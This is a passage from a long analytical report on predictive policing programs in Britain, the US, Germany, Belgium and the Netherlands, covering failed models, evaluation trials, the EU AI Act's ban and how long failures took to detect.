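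The team did not describe the error, but one line of code can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose police charge a man with a stabbing in June, and the dataset wrongly includes an intelligence report that an officer wrote about him in July. The model would learn to associate such reports with stabbings. It would also do well on data from later years if the same code had prepared them. It would fail only in live use, when such reports would not yet have been written.

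West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020) reports that one committee member called the discovery a "stark reminder" that a faulty model could lead to sanctions against people the police had no reasonable basis to suspect. The team replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based only on machine learning. Another member wanted to know, before anyone built a new model, why this one had failed, and suggested that police data might not contain the information needed to predict violence. The team had already begun to explore other versions of the problem.

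The committee also found it hard to judge accuracy in the same exchange. NDAS had built another model to find cases of modern slavery, and a member asked about its figure of 60.6%. The team explained that this was recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, but then said the model missed 17.02%. A model that finds 60.6% of real cases misses 39.4%, so the second figure was probably a share of something else. The committee asked for plain numbers in future: how many people the model would flag, how many it would flag wrongly, and how many it would miss.

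### Why the committee rejected the second version

The team returned in July 2020 with a different design that picked out the 100 people at highest risk and could also help police rank people they were already considering, such as under-25s. Superintendent Nick Dale said early results suggested that the version for this narrower group was more precise than the force's existing way of choosing people, according to West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

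That was the right comparison, because without the model officers would still be choosing people themselves. But a model can do better than officers and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. If officers are right about 5 of every 100 people they choose and the model is right about 10, the model is twice as precise but wrongly flags 90. One committee member said the accuracy of individual predictions was "clearly very low". Another, supported by several colleagues, complained that the team was pressing ahead with the project without properly acknowledging concerns the committee had raised from the beginning.

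The members voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. They said the team had not shown how the model would improve decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or what would protect young people from harmful interventions.

At the same meeting, the force's own data lab said it had tried and failed to predict violence from reports of tension in local communities. Its analyst told the committee that "the signal just isn't there", and the lab dropped the idea. The committee praised the lab for being willing to abandon a project that did not work.

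The committee could only advise, and it worked from briefing papers, so it could hardly have found the mistake in the code, which the developers found themselves. The committee later refused to accept a new model on the strength of unspecified "early indications". NDAS still returned after the vote with a violent crime project, described in West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021). In West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2021), a member again asked for examples of how much the work was contributing.

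### The trial in Shreveport

Researchers can use old crime records to test whether a model predicts well, but not whether using it reduces crime. To test that, they need to compare places that use the predictions with similar places that don't.

The Shreveport police ran such a trial in 2012, randomly choosing which of six districts received the forecasts. Every month, staff identified small areas at higher risk of property crime, and special operations officers concentrated on them, according to CEBCP. The comparison districts used ordinary hot-spot maps. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, the three RAND researchers who later studied Chicago's list, evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*.

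3ie's *Hunt et al. (2014) Predictive policing [United States]* (2014), an entry in a catalogue of policy research, lists the method as a randomised trial with "difference-in-differences", which compares how much crime changed in each group. If burglaries fell from 100 to 80 in the districts using forecasts and from 100 to 85 in the others, the program's estimated effect would be 5 fewer burglaries, not 20.

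The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the prediction method reduced crime, although the forecast districts followed it as planned.

With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. There are only 20 ways to choose three districts out of six, so even if all three forecast districts had done better than every one of the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. The researchers recommended that later trials have both groups use the same tactics with the same effort, according to the National Institute of Justice. They also wanted someone to check whether the forecasts sent officers anywhere that a hot-spot map would not.

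### Burglary alarms in Baden-Württemberg

The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a commercial program based on "near repeats", the burglaries that often follow a first one nearby. When a burglary fitted its pattern, the software raised an alarm for the surrounding area, and police responded there. The pilot covered parts of the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police regions from 30 October 2015 to 30 April 2016.

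The police had the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law evaluate the software. Its researcher Gerstner (2017) analysed police data and ran an online survey with about 700 participants. He found that the software could identify areas of higher burglary risk to some extent, but its effect on crime was unclear and probably moderate. Opinion within the police was divided.

The effect would probably be small even if the software worked well, because it could prevent only some burglaries. Suppose a region has 1,000 burglaries in six months, and 200 of them are near repeats. If the alarms cover half of those, and patrols prevent a quarter of the ones covered, the police prevent 25 burglaries, or 2.5% of the total. Burglary figures can easily vary by more than that by chance from one half-year to the next.

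The effect was even harder to judge because burglary in the state had been rising since about 2008 and stopped rising in 2015, just as the pilot began. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a fall that would have happened anyway could have looked like an effect of the software.

In October 2017 the state's data protection commissioner publicised the study in a press release, *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), and said the software had hardly any positive effects, a harsher conclusion than the researcher's own. The police did not treat the first study as a reason to stop, and they ran a second pilot in 2017 and 2018, which Gerstner (2023) reported on.

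### Bad forecasts or weak use?

Supporters of predictive policing can object that results like these reflect what officers did more than how good the forecasts were. A program reduces crime only if the predictions are right, officers act on them, and what the officers do works. If a trial measures only crime, researchers can't tell which of these went wrong.

This is a reasonable objection to drawing broad conclusions from Shreveport, where the researchers wanted later trials to control the officers' effort. It also applies to RAND's Chicago study, since commanders there had little idea what to do with the list. It applies to PRECOBS to some extent, because the software picked out riskier areas but the benefit was still unclear.

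But weak use by officers cannot explain MSV's failure, because no officer had acted on its scores. It failed on historical data after the team corrected the code.

The objection is also a poor reason to keep paying for a program. A force's existing officers have to use the software in the time they have between calls. If they don't act on the forecasts in an ordinary year, the force gets little for its money, however good the forecasts are. To find out whether the problem is the forecasts or how officers use them, a force can record the predictions for a few months without showing them to anyone, check them against later crimes, and then give them to only some districts.

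### Why Kent stopped paying for PredPol

In the PredPol founders' blind trial with Kent Police, the algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the police analyst. This was good evidence for the forecasts, but the trial didn't test whether patrolling the areas the algorithm flagged would prevent crime.

Kent Police relied on a four-month trial in Medway, during which street violence fell by 6%. The force then introduced the software across the county in April 2013, according to BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. A fall of 6% in one area over four months is weak evidence, because violence goes up and down for many reasons. If Medway had 400 such offences in a typical four months, chance alone would often move the total by 20, or 5%. In early 2018, KentOnline still cited the 6% figure and reported that the force used the program daily.

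Kent ended the arrangement that March. Superintendent John Phillips said officers had found the software "really useful" for proactive policing, but that it was "challenging" to show whether it had helped reduce crime. He called the decision part of an "evaluation of options", and the force linked it to a new policing model, according to Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols*. The public found out months later, when the Financial Times reported it.

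Phillips said that Kent could not tell whether the software had reduced crime. The force had introduced it across the whole county at once, which left no districts for comparison. It therefore based its decision on whether an unproven product suited the new way of working.

### Test scores that nobody acted on

Other British forces built their own models. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which estimated whether people in custody would reoffend, drew criticism for using sociodemographic data. Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, created at least 23 models, according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*.

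The force tested its models regularly. The journalists filed public records requests and obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024. They gave the scores to Eticas, a firm that audits AI, which found that most of the models had low precision. One burglary model's precision was below 10% for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged were false positives.

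The police replied that they had never put the burglary model into use, and that an automated process had kept testing it against an old file. If so, the bad predictions did no harm. But the explanation suggests that for three years nobody looked closely enough at the results to switch the test off.

Bristol City Council had stopped using two other models by June 2023, after its workers raised concerns about the results. The models scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. The police and the council had built them with data from schools, social services and housing as well as police files. The police then wanted to cover five council areas but could not get the other councils to share data, so they went back to using only police data. Council workers noticed that the results had changed. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than people who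 had committed burglaries. Others said that children they knew to be at risk were missing from the results.

The staff knew many of the children and could see when a score made no sense, so they served as an informal check on the models. This check was valuable, but it works only for people the staff already know. When Social Finance, a nonprofit, tried to test the models properly, nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why they stopped using the models.

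The force also had an ethics committee. In 2016 it advised the police to tell the public how and why they were using predictions, but it apparently did not discuss the subject after 2017. A separate ethics group for data science never met, because the force decided that none of its models raised ethical issues. In the West Midlands, developers had to bring every model to the committee, whether or not they thought it raised ethical issues.

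### A system that never reached a test

Belgium's i-Police project ended in December 2025 without producing any predictions to check. The government announced the project after the 2016 terrorist attacks, invited bids in 2017, and in 2021 signed a framework contract worth up to €299 million with a consortium led by the French company Sopra Steria.

Prediction was one of the platform's promised uses. In an opinion piece for the newspaper De Standaard, Rosamunde Van Brakel recalled that artificial intelligence was supposed to help police assess risks and deploy officers before crimes happened. But the main task was more basic. The platform was meant to connect about 80 applications and databases, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium terminates multi-million euro contract for police digitisation project*. Sopra Steria said its role was to manage the program, integrate the systems, move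 the data and support users.

The consulting firm Deloitte carried out an audit in late 2022, and its findings circulated in April 2023, according to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The audit found that the police had unclear priorities, needed to improve communication, and had no clear vision for their digital transformation. It also found that their information management and computing projects did not fit together. None of the findings concerned the accuracy or fairness of any forecast.

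The federal police chief later said the first signs of trouble with i-Police came in September 2023, when the contractor struggled to deliver, according to Belga News Agency's *Police demand 179m euros in damages from Sopra Steria*. At least five months before that, the audit had already described serious weaknesses in how the police ran such projects. The police brought in a crisis manager and reduced the scope of i-Police, but the project continued for two more years. The interior minister, Bernard Quintin, ended the contract after a second Deloitte audit reported a lack of tangible results.

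By then the project had cost €75.8 million, according to The Brussels Times (*Discontinued police project cost Belgium €75.8 million, says Interior Minister*). The police and Sopra Steria are suing each other over who was to blame.

In April 2025, civil liberties groups had called for a ban on predictive policing in Belgium in a report that covered i-Police (Wahl, 2025, *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects*). Quintin's stated reason was the lack of results, so there is little sign that the groups' objections were decisive. The case is better evidence about large computing contracts than about prediction.

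### What made a test hard to ignore

MSV's developers had committed to predicting whether someone would be charged with a first gun or knife offence within 24 months. When the corrected model could not do this, they could not argue that it was helping in some other way. The Dutch police set no such target for CAS, so they could defend it for years.

A comparison group also made it possible to test programs already in use. In Shreveport, any citywide fall in crime would have shown up in the comparison districts too, so the police could not credit the forecasts for it. Kent had only the Medway figure, which nobody could confirm or refute.

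Who could publish the result also mattered. In Baden-Württemberg an outside institute wrote the evaluation, and a regulator with no stake in the software drew attention to it. In the West Midlands the commissioner's office published the committee's criticisms along with the police's replies. Avon and Somerset kept its test scores in its own files until journalists asked for them.

Even with all of this, a police force can keep using a system, as Baden-Württemberg's did. Stopping was easiest in the West Midlands, where no officer yet relied on the scores. It was much harder in Belgium, where the government had signed a contract worth hundreds of millions before it had anything to test.

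The test of MSV was well designed, with a clear outcome and a separate set of data for checking, but it still produced figures that the team later had to abandon. The developers found the error only because they went back to how they had built the dataset. A second team rebuilding the dataset independently from the raw records might have found the mistake before the committee saw the 73% figure.

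## Did the practice end when the programs did?

The practice mostly continued. The closures ended a contract, a grant or a list with a particular name, but police generally kept the crime records and legal powers that the program had relied on. Some forces later built or bought a replacement. Two American cities and the European Union have banned certain kinds of prediction, although the European ban would not have covered some of the programs described above.

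### What replaced the closed programs

Chicago's police used their scores mainly to choose people for warning visits, which officers can also do without scores. The inspector general advised the police to delete the scores but didn't advise them to stop the visits. If commanders pick the names themselves, they no longer risk relying on out-of-date scores, but the people visited still can't find out why the police came.

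Los Angeles adopted a successor, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, in April 2020, the same month it dropped PredPol. Documents that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published in 2021 showed that the police were still using crime data to pick areas for extra attention. They had already abandoned LASER's points-based list of people, so mainly the place-based half of that program carried over.

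PredPol's remaining customers moved to SoundThinking's patrol software, ResourceRouter, which was developed from HunchLab, a former PredPol rival that SoundThinking bought in 2018. Police departments that lost PredPol as a supplier could therefore keep using forecasts.

London's police replaced the Gangs Matrix in 2024 with the Violence Harm Assessment, which is meant to identify the people who cause the most violent harm. Officers had often put people on the old list on thin evidence of gang membership, and the new focus addressed that weakness. But the new tool also ranks named people using police records, and Liberty and other groups warned that it would repeat the old harms. The 2022 settlement let people ask whether they were on the Gangs Matrix, but this is little help to people on the new list unless the police extend the same right to them.

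Police in New South Wales, Australia, began running the Suspect Targeting Management Plan in 2000. Officers repeatedly stopped the people on it, including children, and visited their homes. The state's police watchdog, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, criticised this, and in 2023 the police stopped using the plan on children. Without such a plan, officers can still do many of the same things, because street stops and bail checks are ordinary police work, but they have no standing instruction to keep doing them to particular people.

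### Bans in two American cities

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. But the ordinance lets the city council approve a system if it finds that the technology meets the standards of peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias.

New Orleans followed in December 2020 with an ordinance that also restricted other surveillance technology. In July 2022 the council loosened it to let police use facial recognition when investigating violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live facial-recognition alerts from a private camera network. Neither episode involved crime prediction, but they show that a later council can weaken a local ban and that police may get results from a tool somebody else operates. A city also has no authority over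 federal agencies working inside its limits.

### What the European Union banned

The European Union's AI Act has banned one form of person-based prediction since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) bars anyone from selling or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics". The ban does not apply when the system supports a human assessment that already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

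The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their behaviour, reliability or movements. Almost any computer-generated score of a named person fits that definition, so whether a system is legal depends mostly on whether it relies "solely" on profiling.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, other information can take a system outside the ban, but it has to be "real, substantial and meaningful". An officer who merely signs off on whatever the computer suggests would presumably not be enough. The guidelines give two police examples that are probably illegal:

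- a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status
- a tool that rates children's risk of future violence and property crime partly by the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends, and leads police to register and monitor them

The second resembles the Pasco County sheriff's secret list of schoolchildren, which drew on their friendships and whether a parent had gone to prison.

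Under the guidelines, the ban still allows police to predict where crime will happen. It also allows authorities to predict administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations, and to assess companies. The Act itself excludes systems used only for national security, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. A system used for both must comply with the Act.

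All of this is the Commission's interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that the guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the bans. A suitable case may take some time to reach the court. Regulators could enforce the bans from August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no enforcement action had been announced under any of them.

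### Does a points system count as AI?

The Act applies only to programs that meet its definition of an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, lists what the Commission excludes, including software that only carries out predefined operations, systems based on rules of thumb, and simple prediction systems.

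The ban leaves a large gap. It would not have applied to the LASER list in Los Angeles, because analysts added up the points by hand and no AI system rated anyone.

The exclusions also include systems that improve or speed up established methods such as logistic regression. It is unclear whether that exempts a logistic regression that police train on their own records to forecast crime. If it does, a force could avoid the Act by choosing an older statistical method, even though that method can produce the same errors.

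### How four earlier programs would have fared

None of these four programs was ever challenged in court under the EU ban. Chicago and New South Wales are outside the EU. The Dutch police dropped RTI-G before the ban took effect, and they retired CAS ten months after it took effect, for other reasons. Applying the rules to these programs shows what the ban prohibits and what it allows.

| System | What it rated | Main doubt about applying the ban | Likely result |
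|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list, Version 5 | People with an arrest record | It predicted victims and offenders together | Illegal for choosing whom to warn |
| New South Wales plan | People whom police expected to offend | Officers, not software, may have chosen them | Legal if officers chose the names |
| RTI-G | People's risk of violence | It may have been a fixed points formula | Illegal if it counts as AI |
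| CAS | Squares on a map | It did not rate people | Legal |

Version 5 of Chicago's program calculated a person's score from their age, arrests, injuries and gang affiliation. Police then used the score to warn people they did not suspect of any particular crime. A commander's decision about whom to visit would not satisfy the exception, because it started from the score rather than from facts about a specific criminal activity.

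The police would still have two arguments. The first is that the score covered victims as well as offenders, while the ban covers only predictions of offending. The Act classes predictions of who will become a victim as "high-risk", which means they are legal under strict conditions. The second is that arrests are facts. The guidelines mention "past criminal behaviour" separately from profiling when they describe high-risk systems, and they allow a system that considers past offences to help officials decide on a prisoner's early release.

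Neither argument looks strong enough. A system that predicts offending still does so if it also predicts something else. A drug arrest three years ago has no direct link to a shooting that hasn't happened. The early-release example is also different, since a court has already convicted the prisoner and an official has to make a decision about him anyway.

But the same score could be legal in another setting. Suppose detectives had a witness and phone records connecting a man with a particular shooting, and they looked up his score to help assess his involvement. The exception would probably apply, because their assessment would already rest on facts about that crime. It probably would not apply if they had no evidence and searched the top of the list for a suspect.

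If officers in New South Wales nominated people for the plan from their own knowledge, the Act would not apply, however often police went to those people's homes. If software generated the names from police records, the plan would closely resemble the Commission's example of the tool that rates children. A force could therefore avoid the Act by making a program less automated, even though that would not make it fairer.

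RTI-G, the Dutch violence score, used age, sex, criminal record and police contacts, and until 2017 it also used ethnic background. It resembles the Commission's terrorism example. The justice minister defended it by saying that officers always interpreted the score and never relied on it alone. Their interpretation would help only if they added something substantial, and rumours from the street are neither objective nor easy to verify.

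It is harder to say whether RTI-G was an AI system. If its designers chose the weights themselves and the software only added up the points, it might fall outside the definition. If they derived the weights from data, it would more likely count. The police's written justification did not properly explain where the weights came from, so an outsider could not have told which rules applied.

**CAS.** The guidelines mention CAS in a footnote as an example of crime prediction but do not say whether it was legal. It almost certainly would have been legal, because it forecast burglaries in squares of 125 metres. However, if a system uses such a map to rate a person by the risk score of their neighbourhood, the guidelines treat it as person-based.

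CAS did the reverse by using the addresses of known suspects to rate the neighbourhood, which the guidelines do not discuss. The ban would not apply if an officer looked at the map and then decided to stop someone in a highlighted square, because the officer would be the one assessing that person.

### The stricter rules will arrive in December 2027

A system that rates people's risk of offending is high-risk under the Act if it is not banned. Police who use one will have to assign people to supervise it who have the training and authority to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and stop using it if it does not perform as intended. Chicago would have struggled to meet that standard, since its only training material for commanders described an outdated version of the model.

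The high-risk category, as the guidelines describe it, covers predictions about people, so a map like the one CAS produced appears to fall outside both the ban and the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's statement that any system outside the ban "will nevertheless be classified as high-risk" is therefore too broad.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The rules for police systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

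The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until the end of 2027, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a score that narrowly avoids the ban. Police must still follow data protection law and national rules such as those the German court imposed.

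### Britain is expanding prediction

The AI Act does not bind British police. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that 33 British forces had used some form of predictive policing. Of these, 32 had predicted where crime would happen and 11 had predicted who would commit it. The figures include systems that forces had tried in the past, so they are a better guide to how many forces have used predictive policing than to how many use it now.

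In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study first called the "homicide prediction project". The ministry was testing whether data from the police and other bodies could improve its assessments of who might kill someone. It said the work was only research and used data on people with convictions. Statewatch said the documents showed that police had also shared information about people without convictions, including victims.

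Killings are even rarer than shootings, so almost everyone flagged by a model that predicts killings would probably be a false positive. Research on old records doesn't directly harm the people flagged, but officials who used the model would have to decide what to do about them.

The government's public plans concern places. In August 2025 it announced a national crime map, due by 2030, that would forecast where crime is likely, and provided an initial £4 million to develop it. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. Like CAS, it would depend on records about people even if it named no one. In January 2026 the government also promised a national centre for AI in policing.

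### How a traffic stop revealed a federal program

The newest known program in the United States belongs to the Border Patrol. One night in May, a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant stopped Kyle Olson on an interstate and told him his licence plate was partly obstructed. Olson was driving from California to Wisconsin with cannabis products in his car. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and the authorities later added a drug-distribution charge.

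In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published by the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that the real reason for the stop emerged when prosecutors had to share their evidence with the defence. Olson received a document by a Border Patrol agent assigned to a "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team". The agent had noticed financial activity he associated with drug trafficking and passed the information to local police. Cox identified one such team in Washington State and another in Texas. An Associated Press investigation the year before found that the Border Patrol was also using cameras that read licence plates to pick out drivers. The agencies defended the practice.

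Olson was carrying drugs, but his case doesn't show that the predictions work, because only people whom prosecutors charge get to see documents like his. Suppose agents flag 1,000 drivers and police find drugs in 20 of the cars. Those 20 cases may produce court papers, while the other 980 drivers go home believing that they were stopped over their licence plates. The public would see only the successes and couldn't work out how often the predictions were wrong.

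Giving a different reason for the stop also makes the prediction hard to challenge. Lawyers use the term "parallel construction" when police give a public justification that hides how an investigation began. The Border Patrol never had to show a judge that the financial pattern justified the stop, because the sergeant could cite a licence plate instead. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Cox that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated".

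### New Orleans turned down federal money

On 31 August 2026, New Orleans announced that it would not apply to the Model Cities Initiative, a $300 million federal program that pays for police technology and other public safety measures. The city had a budget crisis and had seriously considered applying, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (2026). Cities that took the money had to cooperate with the federal deportation campaign. Edith Romero, an organiser with the local group Eye on Surveillance, objected that the program would require agencies to share immigration information.

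The decision fits the city's history of resisting police surveillance, but it was not a vote on predictive policing. The objections Ludwig reported were about immigration enforcement and surveillance in general.

The refusal did not reduce the money available elsewhere. Roebuck (2026) reported in *DOJ announces nearly $300M for hiring, technology and crime reduction* that the Justice Department awarded nearly $300 million to four jurisdictions in November. One of them, East Baton Rouge, also in Louisiana, received $63 million, according to KRVS's *East Baton Rouge’s $63M DOJ grant is a boon for the budget* (2026). Federal grants also helped start the programs in Chicago, Shreveport and Los Angeles, and Chicago's closed soon after its grant ran out. Whether the new money pays for predictive policing will depend on what the four jurisdictions buy.

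### Should police test these systems or stop using them?

Supporters of continued use point out that crime is concentrated in a few places and among a small share of people. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the most disciplined and transparent forms of prediction a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. The institute wants police to use the tools carefully, confirm that they work and add safeguards.

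There is a good argument for this. Police have to send patrols somewhere, and without a forecast they will rely on memory and habit, which nobody can audit. A formula can at least leave a record of what it recommended. In the Los Angeles and Kent trials, PredPol's algorithm also chose places better than police analysts did. A broad ban on scoring people could also block helpful uses, such as finding those most likely to be shot and offering them support.

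The evidence for hot-spot policing supports concentrating patrols, but it does not show that forecasting software adds anything to an ordinary crime map. A small trial in Shreveport compared the two directly and didn't settle the question. Supporters can fairly ask for a bigger trial, but they can't yet assume it would favor the software.

Opponents also doubt that police will do the testing, since the Dutch police ran CAS for a decade without establishing how useful it was. Even a tested system can deteriorate. Dutch probation officers used OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. It had a published validation study, which the European Commission's guidelines cited when describing the opportunities such systems offer. An investigation later found that OxRec relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, according to the Future of Privacy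 Forum. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it.

The other argument for prohibition, set out in the AI Act's preamble, is that people should be judged on what they have actually done, not on what a system predicts from their profile. On this view, even a more accurate model would not make it acceptable to keep visiting someone who is under no suspicion. Supporters can reply that a visit offering help is not a punishment, and that police already pay more attention to some people than to others. That reply works for a voluntary offer of a job or counselling, but it is much weaker when the visit also comes with a threat of harsher charges, as it did in Chicago.

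The case for a ban is strongest where a score leads police to stop, search or threaten a named person, because people who are wrongly flagged can rarely find out what happened. Forecasts of places are easier to defend if police test them against a simple map and check who lives in the areas they flag. Santa Cruz's ordinance is a reasonable model for these forecasts. It prohibits a system by default, so anyone who wants to use one must first produce the evidence.

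## How do the kinds of oversight compare, here and with newer AI systems?

Supporters and opponents of predictive policing both need to know how likely anyone is to notice when a program fails. In most of the cases described above, nobody documented the failure until the program had run for at least five years, and the people who found it rarely had the power to stop it.

### Twelve programs compared

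The table covers twelve discontinued programs, counting PredPol separately in each place. Times are measured from first use to detection and rounded to about half a year. "No proven benefit" means that nobody could show the program helped, not that its predictions were shown to be wrong.

| Program | Years in use before detection | Who detected the failure, and with what access | Who confirmed it | What came just before the end | Kind of failure |
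|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's risk scores | 3.5 | RAND, with police data | Police | Federal grant ran out | No proven benefit |
| LASER, Los Angeles | 6.5 | Campaigners, with records they sued for | Inspector general | Police commissioners' questions | Inaccuracy |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | 7 | Inspector general, with police and company data | Inspector general | Budget crisis | No proven benefit |
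| PredPol, Kent | 5 | Police, with their own records | Police | New policing model | No proven benefit |
| PredPol, Plainfield | Found after it ended | Journalists, with predictions from an open server and police records | Police, but only that they hardly used it | Police decided it was not worth keeping | Inaccuracy and disuse |
| Pasco County's list | 5 | Journalists, with public records and former deputies' accounts | Sheriff, in a settlement | News reports and a lawsuit | Illegality |
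| Palantir software, New Orleans | 6 | Journalist, with documents and interviews | Nobody | News report | Secrecy |
| RTI-G, Netherlands | 8 | Journalists, with the police's written justification | Justice minister | News report | No proven benefit, and bias until 2017 |
| CAS, Netherlands | 7 | Court of Audit, with official audit powers | Court of Audit | Police's own review | No proven benefit |
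| Gangs Matrix, London | 5 | Amnesty International, without legal powers | Privacy regulator | Settled lawsuit | Illegality |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | 2 | Research institute, with police data and a survey | Data protection commissioner | Second pilot | No proven benefit |
| MSV, West Midlands | Never used | Its developers, with full access | Its developers | Ethics committee's vote | Inaccuracy |

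The table leaves out i-Police because it never made a prediction, SyRI because it was not a police system, Hesse's software because it is still in use, and the New South Wales plan because the 2023 change there applied to children.

Several entries were hard to classify:

- In New Orleans, the journalist revealed that the software existed and that council members had not heard of it. He did not show that it worked badly.
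- Kent's police never documented a failure as such. They ended the contract when they could not show that the software reduced crime, and the table treats that as their own detection.
- LASER counts as inaccurate because its rules demanded 12 names from every area, however few violent people lived there.
- Chicago's police accepted RAND's result but said it no longer applied. The inspector general confirmed a different problem, the out-of-date scores, more than three years later.
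- The Dutch auditors found that police did not check CAS enough for bias. The minister did not admit that its value was unclear until 2026. The seven years run from 2015, although the police had used CAS in some form for longer.
- Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, date the Los Angeles police's use of PredPol from 2009, which probably includes early research. They give both 2018 and 2019 as the end of LASER, presumably because the police suspended the list before they closed the program. They are also the source for PRECOBS ending in 2019.

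For the ten programs that were in use when someone detected the failure, the median delay was about five and a half years. Using earlier start dates for CAS and PredPol would not change this median, and excluding New Orleans and Kent, the two most doubtful cases, would make it slightly longer.

### Who found the failures, and who ended the programs?

Journalists were the first to detect four of the twelve failures, and campaigners were the first to detect two. Neither group had any special right to see police files. Official auditors, outside researchers, and the police or their developers were each first in two cases.

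Official bodies were more useful for confirming what others had found. Los Angeles's inspector general took ten months to establish that LASER was as arbitrary as campaigners had said, and Britain's privacy regulator spent about a year investigating the Gangs Matrix. Both could demand documents that the campaigners could not get.

The two quickest detections, in Baden-Württemberg and Chicago, came from researchers whose access the police had agreed to early on. These detections took two years and three and a half years, while detection took at least five years for every other program in use. Two cases are too few to prove much, but early access plausibly helps, because an evaluator who has the data from the start doesn't need a tip-off, a lawsuit or an unprotected server.

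In Chicago and Baden-Württemberg, failures were detected early, but the programs did not end early. The nine programs that continued after a failure was detected took between three days and more than six years to close, with a median of about eighteen months. RTI-G and the New Orleans agreement closed fastest, and in both cases the authorities had little to lose. The speed of a closure therefore seems to reflect how little the police wanted the program as much as the strength of the evidence.

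In six of the twelve cases, the main failure was that nobody could show a benefit. Comparing individual predictions with later crimes revealed the problem only in Plainfield and the West Midlands. Racial bias was central to the campaigns against LASER, PredPol and the Gangs Matrix, but only RTI-G closed soon after a report that its formula had used ethnic origin.

### What studies of cancelled algorithms found

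Twelve programs is a small sample, but two studies have looked at larger samples that include systems outside policing. In 2020, Redden and her colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, collected cases from experts, news reports and government documents. They found 61 government decision systems that agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They studied 12 of these in depth and interviewed 23 people.

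They recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so the numbers add up to far more than 61. These were the most common:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

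Including less common factors, such as political intervention and procurement disputes, the total is 147, or about 2.4 per system. Crediting a single newspaper article or audit with ending a program would usually be a mistake.

Doubts about effectiveness came first, as they do in the table of police programs. But this is also the explanation an agency under pressure would prefer to give. Pasco's sheriff, for example, cited his analysts' workload rather than the harassment claims against his deputies.

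The 61 cases include 18 in which authorities banned or suspended a technology in advance, mostly facial recognition, and may never have used it. The 19 legal actions include nine such bans passed by city councils. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them succeeded.

Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had faced critical media coverage and 18 a government review or legal challenge. That suggests outside pressure matters once a system is running. But Redden and colleagues searched mainly for cases that were already public, so they would have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

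*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end, including police software, chatbots and hiring tools. Their owners had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers built a timeline for each algorithm from public sources and compared those that ended quickly with those that lasted.

They identified seven factors that seemed to matter. Four are especially relevant to policing:

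- whether the public knows that the algorithm exists
- whether independent people can test it
- whether the people it affects are its users, who can see it misbehave, or people who may not know about it
- how much other work depends on it

Police programs do badly on the first three. Pittsburgh, for example, experimented with a predictive policing tool for more than a year before the public learned of it. The fourth fits the Dutch cases, where the more widely used CAS outlasted RTI-G.

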